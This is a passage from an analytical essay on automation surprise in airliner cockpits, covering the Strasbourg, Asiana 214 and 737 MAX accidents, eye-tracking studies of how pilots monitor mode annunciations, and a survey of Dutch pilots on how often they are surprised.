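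4. They did not work out that the trim was causing their difficulty. The aircraft eventually pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

Disconnecting the autopilot early would probably have ended the problem. Nobody did so, and pilots in less serious incidents had given Woods and Sarter a possible reason. When the automation did not do what they had programmed, they kept trying to make it do so. Trouble also creates more work just when the crew has the least time for it, because the pilots have to monitor more and talk to each other more, and an awkward interface adds further demands.

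Accidents of this kind are rare. Woods and Sarter say this is because pilots are skilled, including at avoiding features that have surprised them before, and because several things usually have to go wrong together. They easily found coordination problems in simulators. The same problems occurred occasionally on real flights, where most did no harm and only a few contributed to accidents.

### The argument over blame

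Manufacturers could attribute the same accidents to misuse of aircraft that had worked. At a 1997 conference in Washington, C. La Burthe of Airbus Industrie said that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to "crashes of trouble free aircraft". He also complained about human-factors specialists who made statements against automation "per se". These quotations are fragments from a report by people who disagreed with him, so his full argument may have been stronger than they suggest.

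Woods and Sarter had heard similar views from designers. Some said that the system had performed as designed, or that certain pilots were too old or too afraid of computers to understand it. Others said they had only provided what customers asked for. Woods and Sarter paraphrase these remarks and don't count them, so we can't tell how common each view was. The last view has some independent support from Jean-Pierre Daniel, a manager at Airbus's partner Aerospatiale, who told FlightGlobal that his side had added modes to reduce workload, because customers demanded them.

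Woods and Sarter accept that these pressures were real, but they reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that treats the same input differently in different modes. They also reject simply moving the blame from pilots to designers, who work under their own constraints.

They make the same point about training. Airlines wanted shorter courses, so many taught only a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the hardest parts on their own in regular service. Trainers asked designers to simplify the systems, while designers wanted pilots to be better trained. A pilot who then mishandled an unfamiliar mode could appear to be misusing a good aircraft.

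The argument was much older than the A320 and extended well beyond aviation. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes the same pattern in medicine and industry, where people blame erratic individuals for undermining systems that otherwise worked as designed. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, go further and call attributing error a social and psychological process. They admit that researchers in this field are not detached either, because they want to change how organisations and technology work. In their foreword, a parable, managers ask the "enlightened people" how they know their fixes will be worth the cost, which I think is the right question to press, and the enlightened people hesitate.

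### What could count against the account

The claim that both the pilots and the automation contributed to a mode error is true almost by definition. No accident could refute it, and an airline can't use it to decide whether to spend money on displays or on training. To be useful, the coordination account has to predict something that competing accounts don't.

The evidence suggests that the errors are widespread rather than confined to a few careless or incompetent pilots. Most of the pilots in the 737-300 experiment left out the same step when describing an abandoned takeoff. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, calling for near-term action by carriers or their pilots against "commonly occurring" mode errors. But a shared mistake could still come from inadequate training, which a manufacturer could reasonably call the airlines'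 responsibility.

Woods and Sarter predict that better feedback can make up for greater complexity. If the problem were too much automation, adding more would cause more trouble even with good feedback. The A320 can't settle which view is right, because its automation was more autonomous and it also lacked the cue that moving thrust levers gave pilots in earlier aircraft.

The most direct test would give equally trained pilots different displays and the same unexpected mode changes. If pilots with the clearer display missed just as many changes, the emphasis on observability would be hard to defend. A similar test could vary training while keeping the display the same. Wiener's survey gives some evidence that knowledge does not fully protect pilots from surprise, but it relied on pilots' own judgement of what they knew.

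The "going sour" idea is harder to test. It fits almost any accident rate, because it explains the rarity of accidents by the skill of pilots in preventing them, and any accident that does happen by a breakdown in coordination. Woods and Sarter treat it as one sign of such an accident that reviewers say afterwards that all the necessary data was available, but reviewers could say that about many accidents with different causes. A better test would specify the warning signs in advance and check whether flights that show them end badly more often than flights that don't. Woods and Sarter left it to future data to show whether these accidents were becoming a larger share of the risk.

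Later researchers have not agreed on a single account. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes a continuing split between explanations based on individual cognition and those based on how people and machines make sense of events together. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that surprises have different causes, mainly inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state, and that no single remedy can work for all of them. If either cause is enough to produce a surprise, the conditions that Woods and Sarter list need not all be present, and an investigator has to find out which cause was responsible. For example, a pilot who doesn't know that a 737-300 can drop out of vertical speed mode needs training, while one who knows this but misses the change during a busy climb needs a display that makes it hard to miss.

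## Three accident sequences: Strasbourg, San Francisco and the Boeing 737 MAX

After an accident, investigators have to work out from recordings and wreckage whether the pilots lacked knowledge or missed a mode change. Both pilots died at Strasbourg in 1992, so investigators could not ask them what they had intended. The pilots at San Francisco in 2013 survived and could explain what they had expected the aircraft to do.

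### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 from the French airline Air Inter was descending towards Strasbourg in cloud and darkness when it flew into a mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the investigating commission's findings. Fire had destroyed the tape in the main flight data recorder, so the commission relied heavily on a second recorder. Investigators photographed magnetic marks on its tape under a microscope and decoded them by hand.

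The captain first wanted to follow radio beams down towards the opposite end of the runway and then circle round to land. The controller expected a VOR-DME approach, in which a beacon gives the pilots their bearing and distance but they have to manage the descent themselves. The aircraft was too high and fast to begin one straight away. When the controller warned that the captain's plan might mean waiting for three aircraft to take off, the captain agreed to the VOR-DME approach, and the controller gave him headings back to the start of that approach. In his briefing, the captain correctly converted the published descent slope of 5.5% into an angle of 3.3 degrees.

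On the A320, pilots could set a descent as an angle or as a rate. A button on the autopilot panel switched between two pairs of modes: heading with vertical speed, and ground track with flight path angle. The same knob set either the rate or the angle, and the same window displayed it. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as 3.3, while a rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as 33.

An aircraft on a 3.3-degree path descends about 5.8 feet for every 100 feet it travels forward. At 140 knots it covers about 14,200 feet in a minute, so it descends about 820 feet, close to the 800 feet a minute that the commission used as its reference. Entering the same digits as a descent rate makes the aircraft descend four times as fast.

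Under Air Inter's procedures, pilots were to select track and flight path angle before turning back towards the runway. But the controller was giving headings, which are easier to follow in heading mode, and the commission thought the captain might have delayed the change for that reason. The autopilot was almost certainly still in heading and vertical speed mode when he began the descent. He began it in the right place, 11.2 nautical miles from the beacon, and the aircraft hit the mountain 58 seconds later.

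| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 58 | The descent begins, and a white box highlights the new mode label for ten seconds |
| 44 | The rate of descent passes 1,000 feet a minute, roughly the limit for this stage of an approach |
| About 40 | The rate passes 2,000 feet a minute and its display turns amber; the nose is more than five degrees below the horizon |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the planned path |
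| 28 | The captain notices the high airspeed and starts to extend the airbrakes |
| 18 | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its distance from the beacon, but neither pilot calls out the check |
| 16 | The captain remarks that they will have to watch that it doesn't descend |
| 1 | An automatic voice announces a height of 200 feet |

The captain slowed the aircraft without asking why it had sped up. The commission thought this probably meant he was almost totally confident that the autopilot was doing what he had asked. Yet he was wary of the A320 in general. He had delayed moving to it for as long as possible, and less than seven weeks earlier he had overridden the autopilot when another A320 descended unexpectedly fast, for reasons that nobody established. The commission thought he still trusted the basic autopilot modes, which resembled those on his previous aircraft.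 His trust therefore distinguished between functions, as Lee and See would want, but trusting a reliable mode did not protect against a wrong entry.

Both pilots were also new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and they were busy. The final turn had been too tight, and during the descent they talked mostly about getting back on course and configuring the aircraft. The navigation display helped them with the course but did not show the vertical path.

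The vertical information was easier to miss. The vertical speed needle reached the end of its scale at 2,000 feet a minute, and beyond that the pilots had to read two amber digits. Airbus taught pilots to check every selection on the main display, but that display did not repeat the selected angle or rate of descent. The steering guidance looked different in the two modes, but a pilot needed experience to know which symbol belonged to which mode. In vertical speed mode, the guidance was shown as crossed bars, which stayed centred because the autopilot was following the guidance.

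Moving thrust levers would probably have made little difference here, although British Airways pilots thought they gave better information. The commission calculated that the levers would have moved in the expected direction and ended up only about a fifth of their range from the expected position.

The commission did not claim to know how the error happened. It drew up a tree of possible causes and eliminated those that the evidence ruled out, but still could not identify a scenario "with any certainty". It was left with three hypotheses:

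- **The pilots thought they had selected flight path angle.** They may have forgotten to change modes, or pressed an identical button that switched the altitude display between feet and metres. The commission considered this "quite probable".
- **The captain knew he was in vertical speed mode but entered 33 from memory,** because it was the number he had briefed. The commission considered this "quite probable" too.
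- **The equipment failed.** Either the mode button did not work or the panel sent the autopilot the wrong value. The commission called this "not very probable" in one place and "very improbable" in another.

If either of the first two is right, the captain made a mode error, because 3.3 would have been correct in the other mode. But he could have made it without mode confusion. If he knew he was in vertical speed mode and entered the wrong number from memory, a clearer mode label would have given him no new information. A window showing 3300 in full might have helped in both cases.

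The commission's rough frequencies support its ranking. It estimated from incident reports that a crew makes this kind of mode mistake and fails to notice it for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. It knew of only one panel that had corrupted a selected value, in about 1.4 million hours of A320 flying. The commission acknowledged that reporting was poor, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

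The digits also make a corrupted value less likely, since the fault would have had to produce the one rate whose digits matched the briefed angle. But they are not evidence against a broken button, because a captain who pressed it and assumed the mode had changed would have entered the same digits.

The commission could not show that the panel's design had caused the accident, but noted that many pilots made this type of error during A320 training. It thought the risk of confusing the two values was considerable, particularly for a new crew. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* reproduces some of the commission's formal conclusions, including that the design of the vertical mode controls "could have contributed to the creation of the accident situation".

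Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of hitting terrain. According to Flight International, the airline chose not to because the systems produced many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley gave the same reason for individual operators' disuse of automation. In a computer simulation of the flight, the first useful alarm sounded 18 seconds before impact. A crew would typically need five or six seconds to react, and the autopilot another seven to stop the descent, leaving about five seconds to spare. The commission warned against treating these averages as proof, because crews in other accidents had taken genuine alarms for false ones.

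A court later acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer, Bernard Ziegler, of charges relating to the aircraft's design. Flight International also reports that Airbus has since changed the autopilot interface. Later A320 panels show vertical speed with four digits, so 3,300 feet a minute no longer looks like 3.3 degrees.

### San Francisco, 2013

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died. The weather was good enough for the pilots to land by sight. The pilot flying was an A320 captain who was moving to the 777 and had flown it for 33 hours, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. The instructor beside him had 3,200 hours on the 777 but was supervising a trainee on a regular flight for the first time.

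The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the investigation. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes the following sequence:

1. A controller asked the crew to keep their speed at 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. They managed the descent poorly and reached that point well above the normal path.
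2. To descend faster, the pilot selected flight level change, a mode that flies to the altitude set on the panel. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation began a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and no longer controls airspeed.
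4. He lowered the nose and the aircraft descended faster. Neither he, the instructor nor a third pilot observing the approach noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.
5. At 500 feet, the airspeed had just fallen to the intended 137 knots. The engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when it needed about 700. Under Asiana's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the landing, but they continued.
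6. At about 200 feet, the pilots realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, and by then the aircraft could no longer do it.

The unwanted climb was an automation surprise much like those that 737-300 pilots had reported when they left the wrong altitude set on the panel. The pilot noticed it quickly because the aircraft was climbing instead of descending. His correction then triggered a second mode change, which was much harder to notice because he wanted idle thrust. An autothrottle that was still controlling speed would have behaved the same way until it added power to keep the speed from falling below 137 knots.

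The pilot told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. He had some reason to think so, because the 777 has a "wake-up" feature that engages the autothrottle and adds power if the aircraft gets too slow, and Informa Markets reports that his simulator training had included a demonstration. The feature works when the autothrottle is disconnected but not when it is connected and in HOLD, so he would have had more protection with the autothrottle disconnected.

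The crew also almost restored speed control by accident. By informal practice, Asiana pilots on visual approaches turned off both flight directors and then turned the monitoring pilot's back on. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that maintained 137 knots. But the crew followed the practice only loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

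The aircraft had a low-airspeed alert, but Boeing had designed it to prevent a stall during cruise. An aircraft close to the ground with its engines at idle needs an earlier warning, because it can't descend far to gain speed and the engines take time to build up power. The NTSB suggested an alert whose threshold accounts for airspeed, altitude and engine response time.

The NTSB listed four crew failings as the probable cause: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, the crew monitored airspeed poorly, and they delayed abandoning the landing. Investigators later told Flight Safety Foundation that they also considered the other pilots' failure to detect the pilot's error important. The pilot flying did not call out flight level change when he selected it. He selected it just before the instructor set the flaps, according to the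 NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation, so the instructor was probably looking elsewhere.

The NTSB listed the design among the contributing factors. It found that the autothrottle and autopilot systems were complex and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately, which made mode error more likely. The other contributing factors were the crew's nonstandard communication, the pilot's poor training in visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and fatigue. According to Australian Aviation, Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

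The NTSB made 27 recommendations, including 15 to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), four to Asiana and two to Boeing, according to its letter to the airline (NTSB, 2014). It thought a design review could help make the 777's automation more intuitive. It also wanted Asiana pilots to fly by hand more often, because the airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB judged that with more practice, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. This supports Bainbridge's warning about fading skills, although it is an inference about what he would have done.

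According to AIN, NTSB member Robert Sumwalt said other airlines had told him that HOLD was not well understood. Investigator Roger Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its wide-body aircraft since introducing the 767 in the early 1980s. That long service record suggests that the misunderstanding seldom causes a crash, but it doesn't show that pilots understand the mode.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

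The Asiana pilot knew that his aircraft had an autothrottle, but many 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) before the aircraft's first crash. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines affected the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

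On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high.

1. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. Alerts also appeared because the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.
2. The crew retracted the flaps. MCAS responded to the false reading by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down.
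3. The captain raised the nose with the electric trim switches on his control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. This interrupted MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switches.
4. The cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

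No display showed the pilots that MCAS was acting. They could see the trim wheels turning beside them and feel the control column getting heavier while they dealt with the other warnings. Boeing had intended every MAX to alert pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which this one did not have.

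The same aircraft had developed the same problem on its previous flight. That crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, turned off the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. So pilots could survive the failure without knowing that MCAS existed, but they first had to identify the moving stabiliser as the problem to deal with.

Boeing and the FAA then told airlines how to respond, and Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had guidance that the Lion Air crew had lacked. On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on their aircraft failed shortly after takeoff. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew turned off the electric trim motor. But the engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the crew to move the stabiliser by turning the trim wheel by hand. The electric trim came back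 on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

The Ethiopian investigators of this crash concentrated on MCAS and the faulty sensor data. The NTSB and its French counterpart argued that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft, including its speed.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), published in September while both inquiries were still under way, examined how Boeing and the FAA had judged the design safe. As FLYING explains, Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar failure in which the stabiliser moves by itself and for which pilots already had a procedure. On that assumption, they needed no specific training on MCAS. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to unwanted stabiliser movement in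 a simulator, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that would also have set off the other warnings.

The NTSB was concerned that the accident pilots' responses did not match these assumptions. It also criticised FAA guidance that let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction about the effect of several alerts at once. Sumwalt, by then the NTSB's chairman, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. He stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report therefore can't show how much better another crew would have done. But the failure of two trained crews to respond promptly casts doubt on a safety assessment that relies on a prompt response, even if other crews would have responded in time.

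The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account all the possible alerts and indications, and to improve the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as Boeing had assumed. Other recommendations included similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft and better methods of checking assumptions about how pilots handle dangerous failures (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The NTSB could only recommend these changes because it is not a regulator, as it reminded the Senate in testimony.

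The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stops working if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, which prevents a single bad reading from activating it. It moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never so far that the pilot can't counter it with the control column alone. These limits help even if the pilots never work out what is wrong, so the design depends less on the failed assumption that they would. The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every MAX, and pilots have to complete simulator training before they fly one.

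US certification rules in 2026 still allow a manufacturer to count on the crew to deal with some failures. A 2013 rule requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to help pilots manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make in service. The FAA's 2024 revision of its system safety rules requires systems to give pilots the information they need to correct unsafe conditions, and keeps an older requirement to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew.

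These rules do not specify how many seconds a pilot should need to respond or how many alerts a pilot can handle at once. A manufacturer has to justify its assumptions for each design, and the FAA has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA has sponsored research on the subject, including *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023).

### Where the mismatch began

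At Strasbourg, the mismatch probably began when the crew entered a value with the wrong mode selected. The automation need not have changed mode by itself or masked a fault, so the accident lacked the unprompted action that Woods and Sarter associate with surprises. A clearer number in the display window could have prevented the error or revealed it at once.

The Asiana pilot triggered an indirect mode change by moving the thrust levers, and he misunderstood what the autothrottle would do afterwards. He needed to know that HOLD left him without low-speed protection, or to have an autothrottle that kept that protection in HOLD. A clearer number would not have helped him. A more prominent HOLD label might have made him look, but he would still have had to know what the mode did.

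MCAS was missing from the Lion Air pilots' mental model rather than misrepresented in it, so a label reading "MCAS" would have meant little to them. The Ethiopian crew had received guidance and still lost control, so providing the missing information was not enough on its own. Calling all of these accidents "mode confusion" would obscure differences that determine which remedy could work.

Investigators examined these flights because they crashed, so the cases cannot show how often automation surprises pilots or how often pilots recover. The French commission noted that pilots usually catch errors like the one at Strasbourg quickly, and the Lion Air aircraft had landed safely with the same fault the night before. To estimate either rate, researchers also need to count the flights that ended normally.

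## How often surprises occur, and what pilots look at

To study how pilots use automation in more ordinary conditions, researchers have tracked pilots' eyes in simulators and asked pilots to describe their most recent surprise. The surveys capture only surprises that pilots noticed and still remember, so they leave out mode changes that a pilot missed and never learned about, which eye tracking can detect.

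### Twenty pilots on the Boeing 747-400

In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an eye-tracking study of 20 experienced 747-400 pilots. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk Mumaw gave while working for Boeing, appears to describe the same study. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a fixed-base simulator. The second pilot played a role for the experimenters, so participants had no independent colleague to catch their mistakes. After the flight, participants took a test of how well they understood the automation.

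The experimenters planted about ten events. Some were ordinary requests with awkward side effects. For example, a late runway change deleted the takeoff speeds and changed a requirement to cross a point at exactly 9,000 feet to 9,000 feet or above. Three times, once in the climb and twice in the descent, the experimenters displayed a mode label that did not belong in that phase of flight. They changed only the label, not how the aircraft flew.

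Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, reports that pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude, and 25% looking at the navigation display. They spent 2.5% looking at the mode annunciations, or about 90 seconds per hour of flight. A typical glance at the annunciations lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

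Pilots can read a few short labels quickly, so 2.5% may be enough if they look at the right moments. But the pilots often failed to check the annunciations after selecting a mode themselves and often missed changes that the automation made.

Sarter's review gives fuller counts from a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, in which twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a 737 simulator. The aircraft changed mode 418 times over twelve flights, or about 35 times a flight. Pilots looked at the mode annunciation within ten seconds of 47% of the changes and ten to twenty seconds after another 13%. They never checked the remaining 40%. They checked changes they had commanded about as often as changes the automation had made, which is evidence somewhat against the idea that pilots overlook a change mainly because nothing prompted them to look. But the study was small, and pilots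 who have just pressed a button may not check because they feel they already know the result.

The pilot flying checked 56% of the changes and the pilot monitoring checked 65%. The 40% that went unchecked is about the average of their two miss rates, so it probably counts each pilot separately. If the pilots had missed changes independently, both would have missed only about 15% of them. But their misses may not have been independent. In a study of 17 crews that Sarter also describes, both pilots shifted their gaze from the attitude display towards the navigation display when the autopilot was flying the approach.

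*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a similar figure from Boeing researchers, who found that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes even though a green box briefly highlights each one. Mumaw co-wrote the researchers' paper, so the figure may partly reflect the same 747-400 flights.

### Looking without understanding

Each time the experimenters displayed a wrong label, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it. Only one pilot, early in the descent, noticed that a label was wrong. This shows that a glance at the annunciations can be a poor check. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the aircraft was doing what it should, and a pilot who compared its speed and altitude with the flight plan would have found nothing wrong.

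Another event had real consequences:

1. The pilot entered a new cruise altitude in the flight computer.
2. The automation changed from its usual vertical navigation mode, labelled VNAV PTH, to one labelled VNAV ALT.
3. In VNAV ALT, the aircraft would stay level at the top of descent unless the pilot took an extra step.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman report that only four of the 20 pilots restored VNAV PTH in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it, and seven apparently did not look. Many of these pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, and they did not understand why.

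The seven might have benefited from a more conspicuous label or a habit of checking. The nine had already looked, so they needed to register the label and know what it meant for the descent. A plain message that the aircraft would not descend might have helped both groups.

A pilot can look at something without taking it in. Mumaw and Billman point out that his mind may be wandering, or that he may be listening to a complicated radio message. His expectations also affect what he notices. In a well-known psychology experiment, people told to follow part of the action in a video often failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Eye tracking can also make a pilot seem less aware than he is, because people can notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it.

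Asking pilots what they saw can reveal some of these lapses. Sarter describes a study in which experimenters interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots and asked them to recall what their instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They knew that some mode was engaged but often could not recall which one, especially in vertical navigation.

A pilot who can name the mode may still not know what it does, which was part of the problem with HOLD at San Francisco. Mumaw and Billman therefore suggest that appropriate control actions may be the best evidence of awareness, because a pilot usually has to see a change, understand it and predict its effect before responding correctly.

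In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans mentions, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Although the displays had shown every change normally, 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

### What Dutch pilots recalled

Failure rates on planted events, such as those in the 737-300 experiment, do not measure how often pilots are surprised at work. To estimate that, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*, recruiting them through the pilots' association, pilots' websites and briefings before flights.

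The typical respondent was 38, had about 7,500 flying hours and made 28 flights a month. The questionnaire asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 of the 200 described such an event. De Boer and Hurts estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year. They found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

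Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed, and only one led to damage. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot would go one to three years between surprises serious enough to report.

Their definition included very mild events. One respondent said that when a pilot programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back towards the start. He knew why it did this, but was still surprised for "a fraction of a second". A survey that counted only surprises the pilot could not explain would have produced a lower figure.

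### Complacency or sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. One was Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, in which people who check the automation less see less evidence of its failures, so they become more complacent until they miss something important. This model compares a person's attention with an ideal standard, so it treats a surprise largely as the individual's shortcoming.

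In 2016, Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed a sensemaking model in which pilots use their current understanding of the situation to interpret what they see and to anticipate what will happen next. Pilots may overlook signs that do not fit until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore and they have to revise their understanding. That understanding depends on the displays, the procedures and the other pilot as well as on the individual, so a surprise reflects a problem in how they all work together.

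De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each model and compared them with the survey answers. The table shows the percentage of the 180 surprises that pilots attributed to each cause, and they could name more than one.

| | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | May fall considerably | Need not fall | 59% no change; 9% a large fall |
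| How the pilot discovers the mismatch | Through an alert or a colleague | By noticing it himself | 89% noticed it themselves; 7% alert; 5% colleague |
| Main cause | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation | 63% malfunction; 24% wrong input; 21% too much trust; 19% lack of knowledge; 14% poor awareness |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking model fitted on all three points, but a defender of the complacency model has a reasonable answer to each.

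Under the model, trust can fall sharply after one failure, but it need not. Of the pilots, 41% reported at least some loss of trust. A pilot who quickly works out that the automation did what it was designed to do has little reason to trust it less. De Boer and Dekker's statistical test does not distinguish between the two models, because it shows only that the six possible answers were not equally common, and neither model predicts that they would be.

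The question about discovery leaves out the cases that matter most to the complacency model, because a pilot who fails to notice a mode change has no surprise to report if nothing happens. Pilots may also give themselves too much credit. If both pilots misunderstand the automation and one spots the problem and tells the other, a survey of both should get one "I noticed" and one "my colleague told me". Yet pilots gave the first answer about 18 times as often. Perhaps they usually notice at the same moment, or only one is surprised, but some may have forgotten who spoke first. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots might credit themselves to protect their self-esteem, though they consider this explanation slightly far-fetched.

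The evidence about causes is the weakest. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots blamed excessive trust in only 12% of cases and lack of knowledge in 19%. But the 12% is a share of all 315 reasons pilots gave, while the 19% appears to be a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, excessive trust accounts for 21%, slightly more than lack of knowledge. When asked about surprises in general, though, pilots rated lack of knowledge a somewhat more frequent cause, at 3.1 on a six-point scale compared with 2.9 for excessive trust.

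Most pilots blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker treat this as a sign that the pilots misunderstood the system, because aviation equipment is very reliable. They did not check individual cases, though. Some pilots probably did mistake normal behaviour for a fault, but equipment that is reliable overall can still cause many of the rare events that pilots remember. If even half of these pilots were right, equipment faults would account for more surprises than any other cause in the table.

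The survey therefore does not show that the sensemaking model is better, but both the survey and the eye-tracking results suggest that complacency does not fully explain automation surprises. With VNAV ALT, some pilots did not look and others looked without responding. Parasuraman and Manzey's model could account for both groups if the pilots who looked had their attention elsewhere. But looking more diligently would not help a pilot who doesn't know what VNAV ALT does.

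In a 2019 talk, Dekker made a similar point using an accident in which nothing in the pilots' training, documentation or likely experience could have warned them what the automation would do. Telling them to be less complacent would have been useless. However, a single accident can't show how common such cases are.

### What regulators found

The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) opens with the Nagoya crash. The agency's human factors team concluded that the problem extended beyond any one aircraft type, manufacturer, airline or region. According to the report, as quoted by Sarter, incidents involving poor monitoring and poor mode awareness, among other things, were happening "to an unacceptable extent".

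The team also found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it worked, according to FlightGlobal's David Learmount. Pilots disagreed about which modes suited each phase of flight and whether to switch the automation off in unusual situations. The team recognised that airlines and manufacturers were reluctant to pay for changes without a clear link to an accident, but warned that inaction could lead to more accidents.

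A joint government and industry group began a follow-up in 2006 that produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations (Flight Deck Automation Working Group, 2013). According to the NBAA (2014), a business aviation association, the group drew on accidents, incidents, normal flights, and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. While the work was under way, the group credited the industry with major improvements in design and training over the previous decade, but said incident reports still showed crews having difficulty with the automation. Its final report called errors with flight management systems noteworthy and concluded that training alone had not eliminated them.

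Incident reports are good evidence that a problem exists, but they can't show how often it happens, because pilots have to notice an event and then choose to report it. Rosenkrans describes a 737-700 that met turbulence from another aircraft while turning to an assigned heading. The automation dropped out of the mode that was steering the aircraft to that heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before a controller intervened. If no traffic had been nearby, the crew might have found the mistake later and told nobody. None of the Dutch pilots said a controller had revealed their latest surprise, so pilots probably rarely learn of one this way.

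The count also depends on what researchers include. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analyzed US incident reports and covered alerts and automation disconnections as well as unexpected control movements. A disconnection can startle a pilot who was right about the mode.

### How far the frequency can be estimated

A pilot who flies 28 flights a month and has three surprises a year is surprised about once every 110 flights. Airliners have at least two pilots. With two, about 1% of flights would involve a surprise if the same events always surprised both pilots, and closer to 2% if they never did. For a given pilot, about one flight in a thousand would involve a surprise that left the aircraft in an undesired state.

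These figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Pilots forget minor surprises, which lowers the figures. But people tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, and pilots with a good story may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire, both of which raise them. Pilots asked about their latest surprise may instead describe the latest memorable one, making surprises appear more serious than they usually are. The survey also covered pilots in one country, and its answers are about a decade old.

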